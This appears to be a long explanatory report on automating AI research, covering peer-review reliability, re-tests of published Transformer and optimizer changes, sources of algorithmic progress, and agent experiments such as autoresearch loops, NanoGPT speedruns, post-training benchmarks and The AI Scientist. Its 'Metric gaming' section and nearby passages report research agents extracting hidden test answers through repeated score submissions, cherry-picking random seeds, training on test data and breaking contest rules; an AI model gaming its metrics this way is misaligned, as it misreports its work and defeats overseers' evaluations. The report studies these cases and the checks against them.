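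Using several AI reviewers may help less than using several people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. The averaging formula above assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, but reviewers who notice the same problems probably also miss the same ones.

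### Too many papers

The number of papers has grown much faster than anyone's ability to read them carefully. ICLR 2023 had 4,833 reviewed papers, and ICLR 2027 has 40,458. By early November 2026, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews for the 2027 conference. Assuming three hours per review, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that this first round of reviewing took 188 working years.

They also estimate that the correlation between two first-round reviews fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. These estimates allow for the coarse rating scale and include many withdrawn papers, so they are not comparable with the raw 0.15 above. Careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the decline, at least up to 2025, because reviewers of the same paper differed no more than before. But clear "accept" ratings became rarer, and more papers bunched around the acceptance line, where small differences of opinion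 decide the outcome. In 2027 ICLR also used a coarser rating scale and had about three reviews per paper, down from about four.

In simulations based on these ratings, a paper ranked in the top tenth by the average opinion of many reviewers had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one in four chance in 2027. Because the ranking itself comes from reviewers' opinions, the simulations measure reliability and can't show whether the reviewers are right. Final scores, which Huang used, show no such decline in reliability up to 2025.

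Arbuzov and colleagues had no data to test whether AI writing tools caused the flood of papers, but AI can add to the amount of work that needs review. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks the agents had produced so much that the two researchers expected a full review to take them months. A later section covers how papers produced with AI fare with reviewers.

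Organisers have responded by limiting submissions. ICLR 2027 allowed each author at most twenty submissions, and only one if no eligible author of the paper agreed to review other submissions. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post papers before or without peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI in its announcement, "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI". Caps reduce the number of papers but don't make the rest easier to judge. NeurIPS (2026) planned a randomised experiment for its 2026 conference to test how access to an AI assistant changes reviews.

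### Work that no metric rewards

The main reason to keep reviewers rather than rely on a benchmark, despite the noise in their decisions, is that they can reward work whose value no existing metric captures. NeurIPS reminds its area chairs that new approaches can't match the best existing results at first. A conference that accepted only the highest scores would reject these approaches, along with every proof and every paper that poses a new problem. The student's reviewers may value the mathematical argument because it explains something about how models learn, even if it never leads to a better large model.

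Cortes and Lawrence attribute half of the variation in the 2014 scores to subjective opinion but warn against trying to eliminate it. Reviewers sometimes disagree because they care about different problems. If they all had to apply one fixed standard, they would agree more, but a paper that the standard undervalued would have no reviewer to defend it.

How often reviewers use this freedom well is less certain. Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years and found that review scores correlated with later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of value, but the result suggests that reviewers can't reliably pick out the most influential work. NeurIPS also acknowledges that unfashionable subjects often don't get fair treatment.

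Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, which gives unusual work several chances, but each attempt is slow. Jiang and Ng built their tool after one of them met a student whose paper had received six rejections in three years. The student got comments about every six months, whereas each of Hugging Face's small test runs took a day and a half.

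## Do publishable ideas improve models, and do improvements need new ideas?

The doctoral student's training method passed peer review and then failed to improve a large model. To find out how common such failures are, several groups have tested published methods that were reported to improve language models, all under the same conditions. Most of the reported gains shrank, and many disappeared.

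### Re-tests of changes to the Transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google ran the best-known re-test, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), when the Transformer was a little over three years old. They wanted to know why the most widely used models contained so few of the many changes researchers had proposed to the Transformer. They built more than 40 of these changes into one program, based on a model with 223 million parameters. They kept either the size or the computation of nearly every version close to that of the original, and tested the versions on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

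Most of the changes did not help much. Many of those that did were minor, such as a different activation function (the formula each unit of the network applies to its input). Other helpful changes made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase that the team used for its tests.

The team checked its own work for mistakes. It wrote to the inventors of 12 methods, and the six who replied all confirmed that it had implemented their methods correctly. It also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing method, the Universal Transformer. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. Narang and colleagues concluded that improvements to the Transformer often fail to transfer from one program or task to another.

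Zhao, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), with 19 mostly newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They compared average scores on 12 benchmarks, because models with similar losses can score very differently. One change raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average score by 16 percentage points.

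Six of the 19 changes appeared to help, six appeared to do harm, and seven made no clear difference. If all 19 changes were useless and each had a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the six improvements remained. The team then tried to train a model of 3 billion parameters with each, and training with one of them, HybridNorm, broke down in all three attempts.

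In the other results at 3 billion parameters, seven changes that had looked at least slightly helpful at the smaller size all beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team trained the unmodified model only once at this size, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look good. But the smallest gain was more than four times the standard deviation between repeated runs at 1.2 billion parameters, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them. The strict count of two therefore probably understates how many of the changes work.

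### Re-tests of training methods

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters based on its errors on each batch of text. Most developers have long used AdamW, and many papers claim that a new optimizer trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford tested ten alternatives against AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025).

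They tuned AdamW as carefully as the other optimizers. For each one, they varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They measured an optimizer's speed-up over AdamW as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount that optimizer used. This measure is similar to a compute multiplier.

The best speed-up was about 1.4 times for models with 130 million parameters, 1.3 times for models with 300 to 520 million, and 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. At the largest size, the faster optimizers no longer produced better benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.15%, and Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, averaged 66.98%. Curves fitted to the results predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters.

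That forecast may be wrong. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model far larger than any in the study, used a variant of Muon. Careful re-tests can also give conflicting results. A similar study at about the same time ranked other optimizers above Muon, and Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to that study's smaller batches of text.

### Why published gains shrink

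Weak baselines explain much of the difference for optimizers. Several papers compared their new method with AdamW run with settings copied from an old recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as many papers claimed for their new optimizers. The inventors of the optimizer Soap tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to the re-measured value.

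A re-test can also be unfair to the new method. Narang and colleagues mostly used the same settings for every version, and Zhao and colleagues did not tune each method separately. Yet similar methods can need very different settings. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful change should work without special tuning. That is reasonable for a busy engineer, but it will reject some methods that would have been worth tuning. Zhao and colleagues also could not fit the full version of HyperConnections into their shared program, so its poor result is only weak evidence about the original method. These objections apply much less to the optimizer study, which tuned every method and still found that most of the claimed gains disappeared.

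Small experiments are another cause, because an inventor who tests a method only on models with 130 million parameters may honestly report a gain that mostly disappears at 1.2 billion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think it is unclear how much small experiments can reveal about what works in the largest models, although researchers can already make some predictions from very small models.

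Selective reporting probably adds to the problem, but it is harder to measure because failed attempts mostly stay private. If many research groups test useless methods, a few will get positive results by luck, and those groups are the most likely to write papers. Lucky results are especially common with reinforcement learning methods because their results vary so much between runs. Researchers can also choose to compare two methods at a point in training that favours their own. Wen and colleagues found that the leading optimizer can change several times during training, so a comparison before the end can favour the one that ends up worse.

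### Rare ideas and routine improvements

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that improving a model mostly doesn't require ideas that reviewers would call new. The company was answering the objection that AI can't drive progress by itself while people still choose the problems. It argued that great ideas, such as the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), arrive years apart, and that most progress between them is incremental. Developers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic said that its model Claude excels at this kind of work, so AI could automate much of what advances the field even if it never learned to choose problems well.

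Anthropic sells Claude, and its argument rests partly on a broad reading of AI's history. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at MIT, examined the same history with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made compute 22,000 times more effective between 2012 and 2023, and the team tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

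The study first removed newer components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. A small modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, but multiplying the separately measured gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

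The team then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one, which takes more computation to reach. Most of the smaller changes showed no such growth. By extending the trend to the amount of computation that notable models used in 2023, and adding estimates from other research, the team arrived at this breakdown:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Multiplier | Share of the total |
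|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the multipliers are multiplied together, the shares are ratios of their logarithms. The Transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 0.72. The other changes, including mixture-of-experts models, together give a factor of 2.6 in eleven years, or about 9% a year.

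These figures support a strong reply to Anthropic's argument, which Gundlach and colleagues don't discuss. Great ideas may be rare, but two advances account for 88% of the gain that the team could explain, and both were published research. One is the Transformer, and the other is Chinchilla scaling, the better balance of model size and training data that DeepMind described in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may likewise depend on finding new designs rather than refining old ones.

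The Chinchilla result doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. It came from careful measurement rather than sudden insight, and it corrected an earlier published rule that was wrong partly because of small experiments. An AI system that is good at running experiments might well have found it.

The breakdown is also very uncertain. The biggest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the trend extends to more than a million times the lowest computation in the fitted data. A small error in the slope would change the factor of 352 considerably. But the two large advances still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction.

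A more serious limitation is that the team could study only changes it knew about. A frontier company may have made hundreds of small improvements that it never published, and no outsider can measure their effect. The total of 3,360 also omits gains from better training data, the aim of much routine work, including the engineer's cookie-notice filter. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, notes that better data may explain most progress in software. Even if small, routine changes made up the whole difference between 3,360 and 22,000, the two large advances would still account for 72% of the gain on a log scale (ln 1,309 / ln 22,000). But that share covers the whole period from 2012. Better data could easily have become the main source of new gains once every leading developer had switched to the Transformer.

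The Transformer's growing advantage also gives Anthropic a partial answer. If a design gains more from each increase in computation than its predecessor did, a company can benefit from one old idea for years by building ever larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing mixture-of-experts models would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, and nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers of the same size. Making the larger models work still takes the routine scaling and fixing that Anthropic describes. Gundlach and colleagues' measure attributes the resulting gains to the Transformer and largely leaves out the engineering that keeps a big training run stable.

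The next large idea is less certain to appear first in a paper. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought the same gain as using ten times as much training computation. OpenAI released the first prominent one in 2024 without publishing its training method.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

If most improvements are routine, an AI system might greatly improve other models without being a good researcher in any wider sense. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common remark that today's agents contribute to frontier research by themselves but pick only the low-hanging fruit. The experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) fits this description, since the agents completed the engineering for two research projects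 but produced papers that expert judges rejected.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models what such uneven ability could lead to. It distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. In the model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. Better algorithms make an AI system better at finding still better algorithms, even if it gets no better at running a factory or advising a client. This uneven progress could happen if larger models surpass people at well-defined optimisation while a shortage of suitable data limits their other skills.

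Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. They expect narrow progress would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might later spread further. Their division also differs from the one between the two research criteria. Narrow capabilities might be enough to meet the model-improvement criterion repeatedly. Writing a paper that experts find new and significant takes more than optimisation, but it doesn't require every skill the economy values.

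AI may also help with only some of the work of improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, than where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of network. Suppose that two steps each use half of a company's computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total computation falls to 55% of what it was, an efficiency multiplier of about 1.8. However much AI improved that step, the multiplier could not exceed 2. Progress would be fast at first, then stall until somebody improved the other step. Routine work would not be enough if that step needed an idea as original as the Transformer.

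No one knows how soon such a limit would matter. In a research note from METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, two of the economists wrote that they did not find the evidence overwhelming for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including narrow capabilities.

### How well one success predicts the other

Between about a tenth and a little over a third of published changes to the Transformer seem to improve a model when re-tested. Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements among the more than 40 changes in the 2021 study. Of the 19 changes they tested themselves, two passed the strict test at 1.2 billion parameters and seven beat the unmodified model at 3 billion. These proportions don't apply to proofs, new benchmarks or the many other papers that don't claim to improve a model.

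Even for methods whose papers do make this claim, the re-tests can't show whether accepted methods work more often than rejected ones. To find out, somebody would have to test rejected methods in the same way. If those worked just as often as accepted ones, a company would learn nothing about a method's usefulness from its acceptance at a conference.

A company can still profit from a literature in which most methods fail, because screening them is cheap. Each of Zhao and colleagues' tests at 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on a machine with eight chips. Testing all 19 changes on one such machine would take less than two weeks and cost about $5,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The few successes also accumulate. Zhao and colleagues' unmodified model already included an activation function and a normalisation method that had done well in the 2021 re-test, so each new change had to improve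 on earlier published successes.

The larger an improvement is, the more likely it is to involve a new idea. A multiplier of 1.1 is weak evidence of one, since it could come from cleaner text or faster code. A very large multiplier is much more likely to involve something reviewers would consider new, though they may not be able to tell how large it is when they read the paper. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the Transformer gave a multiplier of about 77 with the computation available in 2017, and several times that by 2023.

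## What have automated systems achieved when a fixed metric judges them?

The engineer tested her cookie-notice filter by changing one thing, training a small model, reading its loss and deciding whether to keep the change. A research agent can repeat these steps hundreds of times without a break. Most of what automated AI research has achieved so far comes from this loop.

### The basic loop

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a very simple automated system called autoresearch in March 2026. A person writes a goal and some rules in a plain text file. An AI agent reads the file and edits the code that trains a small language model. After a short training run, an evaluation program scores the resulting model. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved; otherwise, it restores the old code and tries something else.

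Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported that Karpathy left the agent running for two days. It completed 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, which matters little when the agent can complete one about every four minutes.

According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the changes that the agent found on a 12-layer model also helped a 24-layer one. The larger model's time to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a compute multiplier of about 1.12. But a model that trains in two hours is still tiny, so the benefit of Karpathy's 20 changes could fade at larger sizes, as the new optimizers' advantage did in the Stanford re-tests.

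Karpathy expects every frontier company to run such loops on small models and promote the best ideas to larger ones. He granted that a company's training code is far more complex than autoresearch's 630 lines, but said extending the method to it was "just engineering". Some critics replied that companies had automated such searches for years under the name AutoML. But those older systems mostly varied a design at random or by an evolutionary rule, while an agent can read papers, write arbitrary code and use the results of failed runs.

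### Three training recipes and 1,197 trials

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much that last ability helps. They gave teams of agents three public training programs to improve. Each agent specialised in one aspect, such as the optimizer or the training data, and all could read a shared record of earlier trials. Once a search started, nobody chose experiments for the agents or repaired their failures.

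| Task | Trials | Improvements | Starting result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the loss of a model that fits into 16 megabytes | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 |
| Raise a small language model's benchmark score | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 |
| Train an image classifier to 96% accuracy in less time | 97 | 4 | 26.36 s | 25.15 s |

Only 45 of the 1,197 trials, or 3.8%, improved on the best result so far, a rate close to Karpathy's. Another 592 ran properly but did not improve on it, and the rest crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy.

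The three gains, 0.8%, 38.7% and 4.6%, probably reflect the starting programs more than the agents. The 16-megabyte task began from a public record that other people had already worked hard on. In the benchmark task, by contrast, an agent noticed that the program used a slow routine for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others, and switched to a faster one. Later trials used the saved time for more training, raising the target amount of text about tenfold. Part of the image classifier's speed-up came from skipping accuracy checks that served only to log progress. These changes satisfy the model-improvement criterion, but few reviewers would call them new. Ning and colleagues describe the agents as combining known techniques.

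The team then repeated 200 trials of the 16-megabyte task without the shared record and told the agents only the best score so far. The number of improvements fell from 16 to 3. The agents kept proposing changes that made the evaluation too slow, and 61.5% of trials exceeded the time limit, compared with 19.0% when the agents could read about earlier failures.

Luck affects these searches as much as it affects single training runs. In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a Karpathy-style loop 50 attempts at training a small model within 20 minutes. Three attempts helped, and the loop reached a loss of 1.020. A more elaborate system, which used the same underlying AI model but planned its experiments and kept notes, reached 0.970. But when they ran the elaborate system's experiments five times from identical starting points, the results ranged from 0.964 to 1.020. A single run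 of each system is therefore weak evidence about which is better.

### Anthropic's code-speed test

Anthropic tests every new Claude model by asking it to speed up the same small training program. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

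The rise from 3 to 52 is a fair comparison between models because the task stayed the same. Anthropic warns that it doesn't mean Claude could make the company's own training 52 times as fast, since the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A company has usually removed the obvious waste from code that costs it millions of dollars to run. METR (2026) similarly says of such benchmarks in general that an agent may do well on "textbook" or "toy" problems and still be unable to contribute to a highly optimised frontier algorithm. The human figure also covers at most a day's work, so it is a poor guide to what a good engineer could do in a month.

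### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a better test of whether agents can improve something that people have already optimised. Participants in this public contest try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as efficiently as possible. METR (2026) traced how training became 31 times as fast over the contest's history. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ideas 1.6. On a log scale, invention accounts for about 14% of the progress, so an agent that never invented anything could still have contributed a lot. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person, though METR judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow.

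Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger attempt in May. The company let two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, work for about two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The agents could change little except the optimizer and its settings. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The runs took about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at $2 an hour.

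The agents did not achieve these results entirely on their own. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become stuck on one method. The agents also drew heavily on methods that human contestants had just published. When the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

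The agents also sometimes tried a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate to suit it, and then dropped it. Many published comparisons treat AdamW just as unfairly. Prime Intellect suspects that some of the rejected methods deserved a fairer trial.

Prime Intellect's follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, ran 18 models without internet access so they could not copy the latest human records. Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in just under nine days, which is 82% of the way to the latest human record claim of 2,600. GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could draw on the public records. Without them it reached only 3,234, although it also had much less time.

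Most of the models proposed similar changes, but the best ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline results with three random seeds, returned to old failures after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one unlucky run, or treated a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was bad. This suggests that research judgement may partly be skill at handling noise, a skill that a fixed metric can reward.

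No run produced a fundamentally new method. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found similarly little novelty across a wider range of work. They gave seven models 36 automatically scored tasks and had AI judges assess the novelty of each model's best solution to each task. The judges rated only 3 of the 252 solutions novel. The exact count means little, because AI judges of novelty are unreliable, as Kanke's experiment showed. The tasks also rewarded only a higher score, so the agents had no reason to try anything new if an old technique would do.

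### Training a model after the main run

After its main training run, a model can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Developers fix this in post-training, the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. PostTrainBench tests how much an agent can raise a small model's score on a benchmark in ten hours with one chip.

In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 1,338 such attempts and concluded that agents carry out the work reliably. The agents prepared data, repaired failures, and on average improved the model on every benchmark. The conclusion is a little generous, because the team could confirm that training started in only 900 of the attempts.

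The agents' weakness was that they rarely reconsidered their approach. Among 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, only 74 (2.1%) differed in training method, data source or sequence of stages. Their initial choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually adjusted all the model's parameters, while Codex usually adjusted a small set of them. Both kept refining their first choice even when scores stayed near zero.

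Lim and colleagues tried to fix this by giving an agent a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent to review its results. The agent's average score rose considerably. It adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details but none of the 21 that would have changed its strategy. When a person told it once, mid-run, to switch strategies, it did so competently and scored up to 17 points higher than when it continued on its own.

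Newer agents have achieved much more. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight chips each and let them post-train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, for 104 hours. The agents received no research advice and could not consult a stronger model. They raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3. The version that Qwen's developers had post-trained to follow instructions scored 66.5. The whole effort cost about $11,800.

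On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, their model scored 48.2 and the developers' version scored 47.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents' model was better at multi-step tasks and worse at logic and mathematics. Another Qwen version, which reasons at length before answering, scored much higher, at 63.0. The agents also had indirect help from stronger models, which had generated much of the public data the agents used.

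Even these four agents all chose the same public collection of worked solutions as their main data within the first hour, and they never ran a clean comparison with another source. They used a sequence of known methods, which was enough to match a professional team on this task.

### A research problem with a single score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project at Anthropic published in April 2026, set agents a question from alignment research. If people one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, how can a weak supervisor train a strong student well? The team used a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and it learned only from the teacher's often mistaken labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that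 a method recovers:

recovered share = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the teacher's own accuracy, *c* is the student's accuracy when it learns from correct labels, and *s* is the student's accuracy with the method being tested. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and a student that learns from correct labels scores 80%, a method that brings the student to 70% has recovered half of the gap.

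Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and recovered 97%. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computation. The comparison somewhat favours the agents. They had about seven times as many hours, if the two researchers worked eight-hour days, and they could invent new methods while the researchers tuned published ones. They could also send predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked.

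Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports tests of the agents' methods on other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on programming problems. The 47% was still about double the human result. The second method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on programming.

The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives it a recovered share of 78%, well below the best. The result is therefore weak evidence about the other methods, especially since Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied this one too crudely. Still, this was the agents' one attempt at improving a commercial model, and the method, like the student's training method,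 worked well on small models but showed no clear gain on a large one.

### Metric gaming

The same experiment produced some of the clearest examples of metric gaming by research agents. The agents had no access to the correct test answers, but they could submit predictions and see the score. Some used the scores to extract answers to the five questions where their predictions were least certain. They changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted the full set. If the score rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was.

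Other agents trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored highest and built the next version on it. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 seeds will score nearly two points above the average, even though the method hasn't changed. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On the programming problems, an agent ran the code it was supposed to assess and checked whether it worked.

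None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Detecting them required looking at how an agent had reached its result, because a stolen answer raises the score just as a learned one does. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and it recommends that people inspect the methods of automated researchers as well as their results. When the team patched one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

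A held-out test, which the agent never sees and cannot query, removes the feedback that makes stealing answers possible. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, for example, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) let agents submit many solutions but made them choose a final one before learning any of the hidden test scores. Such a test also corrects for luck. When Zhou and colleagues' agents re-evaluated 23 of their best models, 19 scored lower than they had the first time. The average drop across all 23 was 0.4 points, about half the margin by which their final model beat the developers' version on the tests the agents could see.

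Testing on held-out questions doesn't reveal every shortcut, though. In the weak-to-strong experiment, some shortcuts on mathematics and programming also worked on the harder questions the team had held out, because those questions shared the same patterns. The team advises testing a finished method on entirely new datasets. Held-out tests also don't help if the metric measures the wrong thing, as users' approval did for GPT-4o.

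More capable agents don't necessarily cheat less. Lim and colleagues used the older Claude Opus 4.6 for their later experiments partly because newer Claude models sometimes trained on the test data. But the rules of a task can greatly affect how much agents cheat. Some models in Prime Intellect's early speedruns exploited the statistical test for new records. For the follow-up, the company fixed the seeds, required eight runs for every claimed record, and locked the checking program. An AI monitor audited the runs every hour and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

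### Changes to companies' real models

Companies have published few cases in which an automated search improved a commercial model. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, had made a matrix operation used in training Gemini 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up about 5% of it. The 1% reduction is a compute multiplier of about 1.01, far below the results on small benchmarks, but it would save $1 million on a $100 million training run.

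OpenAI gave a larger but vaguer example in July 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this work. Outsiders can't easily tell which decisions Sol made and which the researchers made, so Sol's role could have been anything from skilled assistant to nearly independent researcher.

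Agents also save time on work that wouldn't improve a metric. When a routine software upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little further guidance. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. The goal was as clear as in any benchmark, because success meant that the jobs stopped crashing.

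### What the successes have in common

In every successful case published in enough detail to judge, the agents could influence their score only by doing the work, or the researchers at least tried hard to ensure this. Ning and colleagues, for instance, used a separate program to measure their image classifier's training time instead of letting the classifier report it. Such precautions matter even when an agent isn't trying to cheat. In Hogan and colleagues' study, a smaller model had to write part of the scoring code itself and got a unit conversion wrong, which made all 33 of its experiments worthless.

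The trials also took little compute. In the loops described above, about one attempt in 25 helped. Reflection's main run for Beam took nearly four weeks, so at the same success rate, running 25 attempts at that scale in sequence would take almost two years and yield about one improvement. The loop can therefore help a frontier model only through proxy experiments whose gains transfer to it.

Results came back within minutes in Karpathy's loop and within a few hours in most of the others. Even so, Zhou and colleagues' agents spent 87% of their time waiting for training runs and evaluations and less than 4% reasoning, so faster reasoning would have saved little time. Ning and colleagues add that quick results help only if they are trustworthy, and they consider the loop poorly suited to questions that rely on subjective evidence.

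People chose the goals. They decided that training a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 made a good contest, and that recovering a performance gap was a reasonable stand-in for supervising a more capable AI. Anthropic picked the weak-to-strong problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and says that most alignment problems are much less tidy. Its researchers now expect the main bottleneck to be designing metrics that agents can pursue without overfitting to them. Anthropic has also begun to test whether Claude can choose good next steps in an investigation, but the agents in these experiments never had to decide which question was worth asking.

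## What have automated systems achieved when expert reviewers judge them?

A benchmark gives an agent a question and a scoring rule. In open-ended research, such as writing a paper, the agent has to choose its own method, decide what evidence would answer its question, and judge when the work is good enough to submit. Reviewers have accepted a few papers by AI systems, but agents' papers have usually looked worse the more closely people examined them.

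### The AI Scientist

The best-known attempt to automate research is The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and researchers at several universities. Lu, Lu and colleagues describe it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, March 2026). A person names a field, and language models do the rest. They propose ideas and drop any that a literature search shows to be too similar to earlier work. They then write code and run experiments in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main study and ablations. At each stage the system tries many versions of the code, repairs some that crash, and develops the most promising one. Finally, it fills in a conference template section by section, searches for papers to cite, and passes the manuscript to an automated reviewer.

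The team submitted three of the system's papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop that collects negative results. The organisers, who had agreed to the experiment, told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and, according to Sakana AI, above 55% of the human-written papers. The team withdrew it, as planned, but the organisers said they would otherwise almost certainly have accepted it. The other two papers did not reach the threshold.

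People chose the papers but did not edit them. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report, in a longer version of the paper with the same title, that the system generated 161 ideas, of which the team selected three. The system then made 30 attempts at the experiments and wrote 37 manuscripts, many of them alternative versions of the same paper. The team picked three manuscripts after checking that the code ran and matched the idea, and that the text had no broken citations or missing figures.

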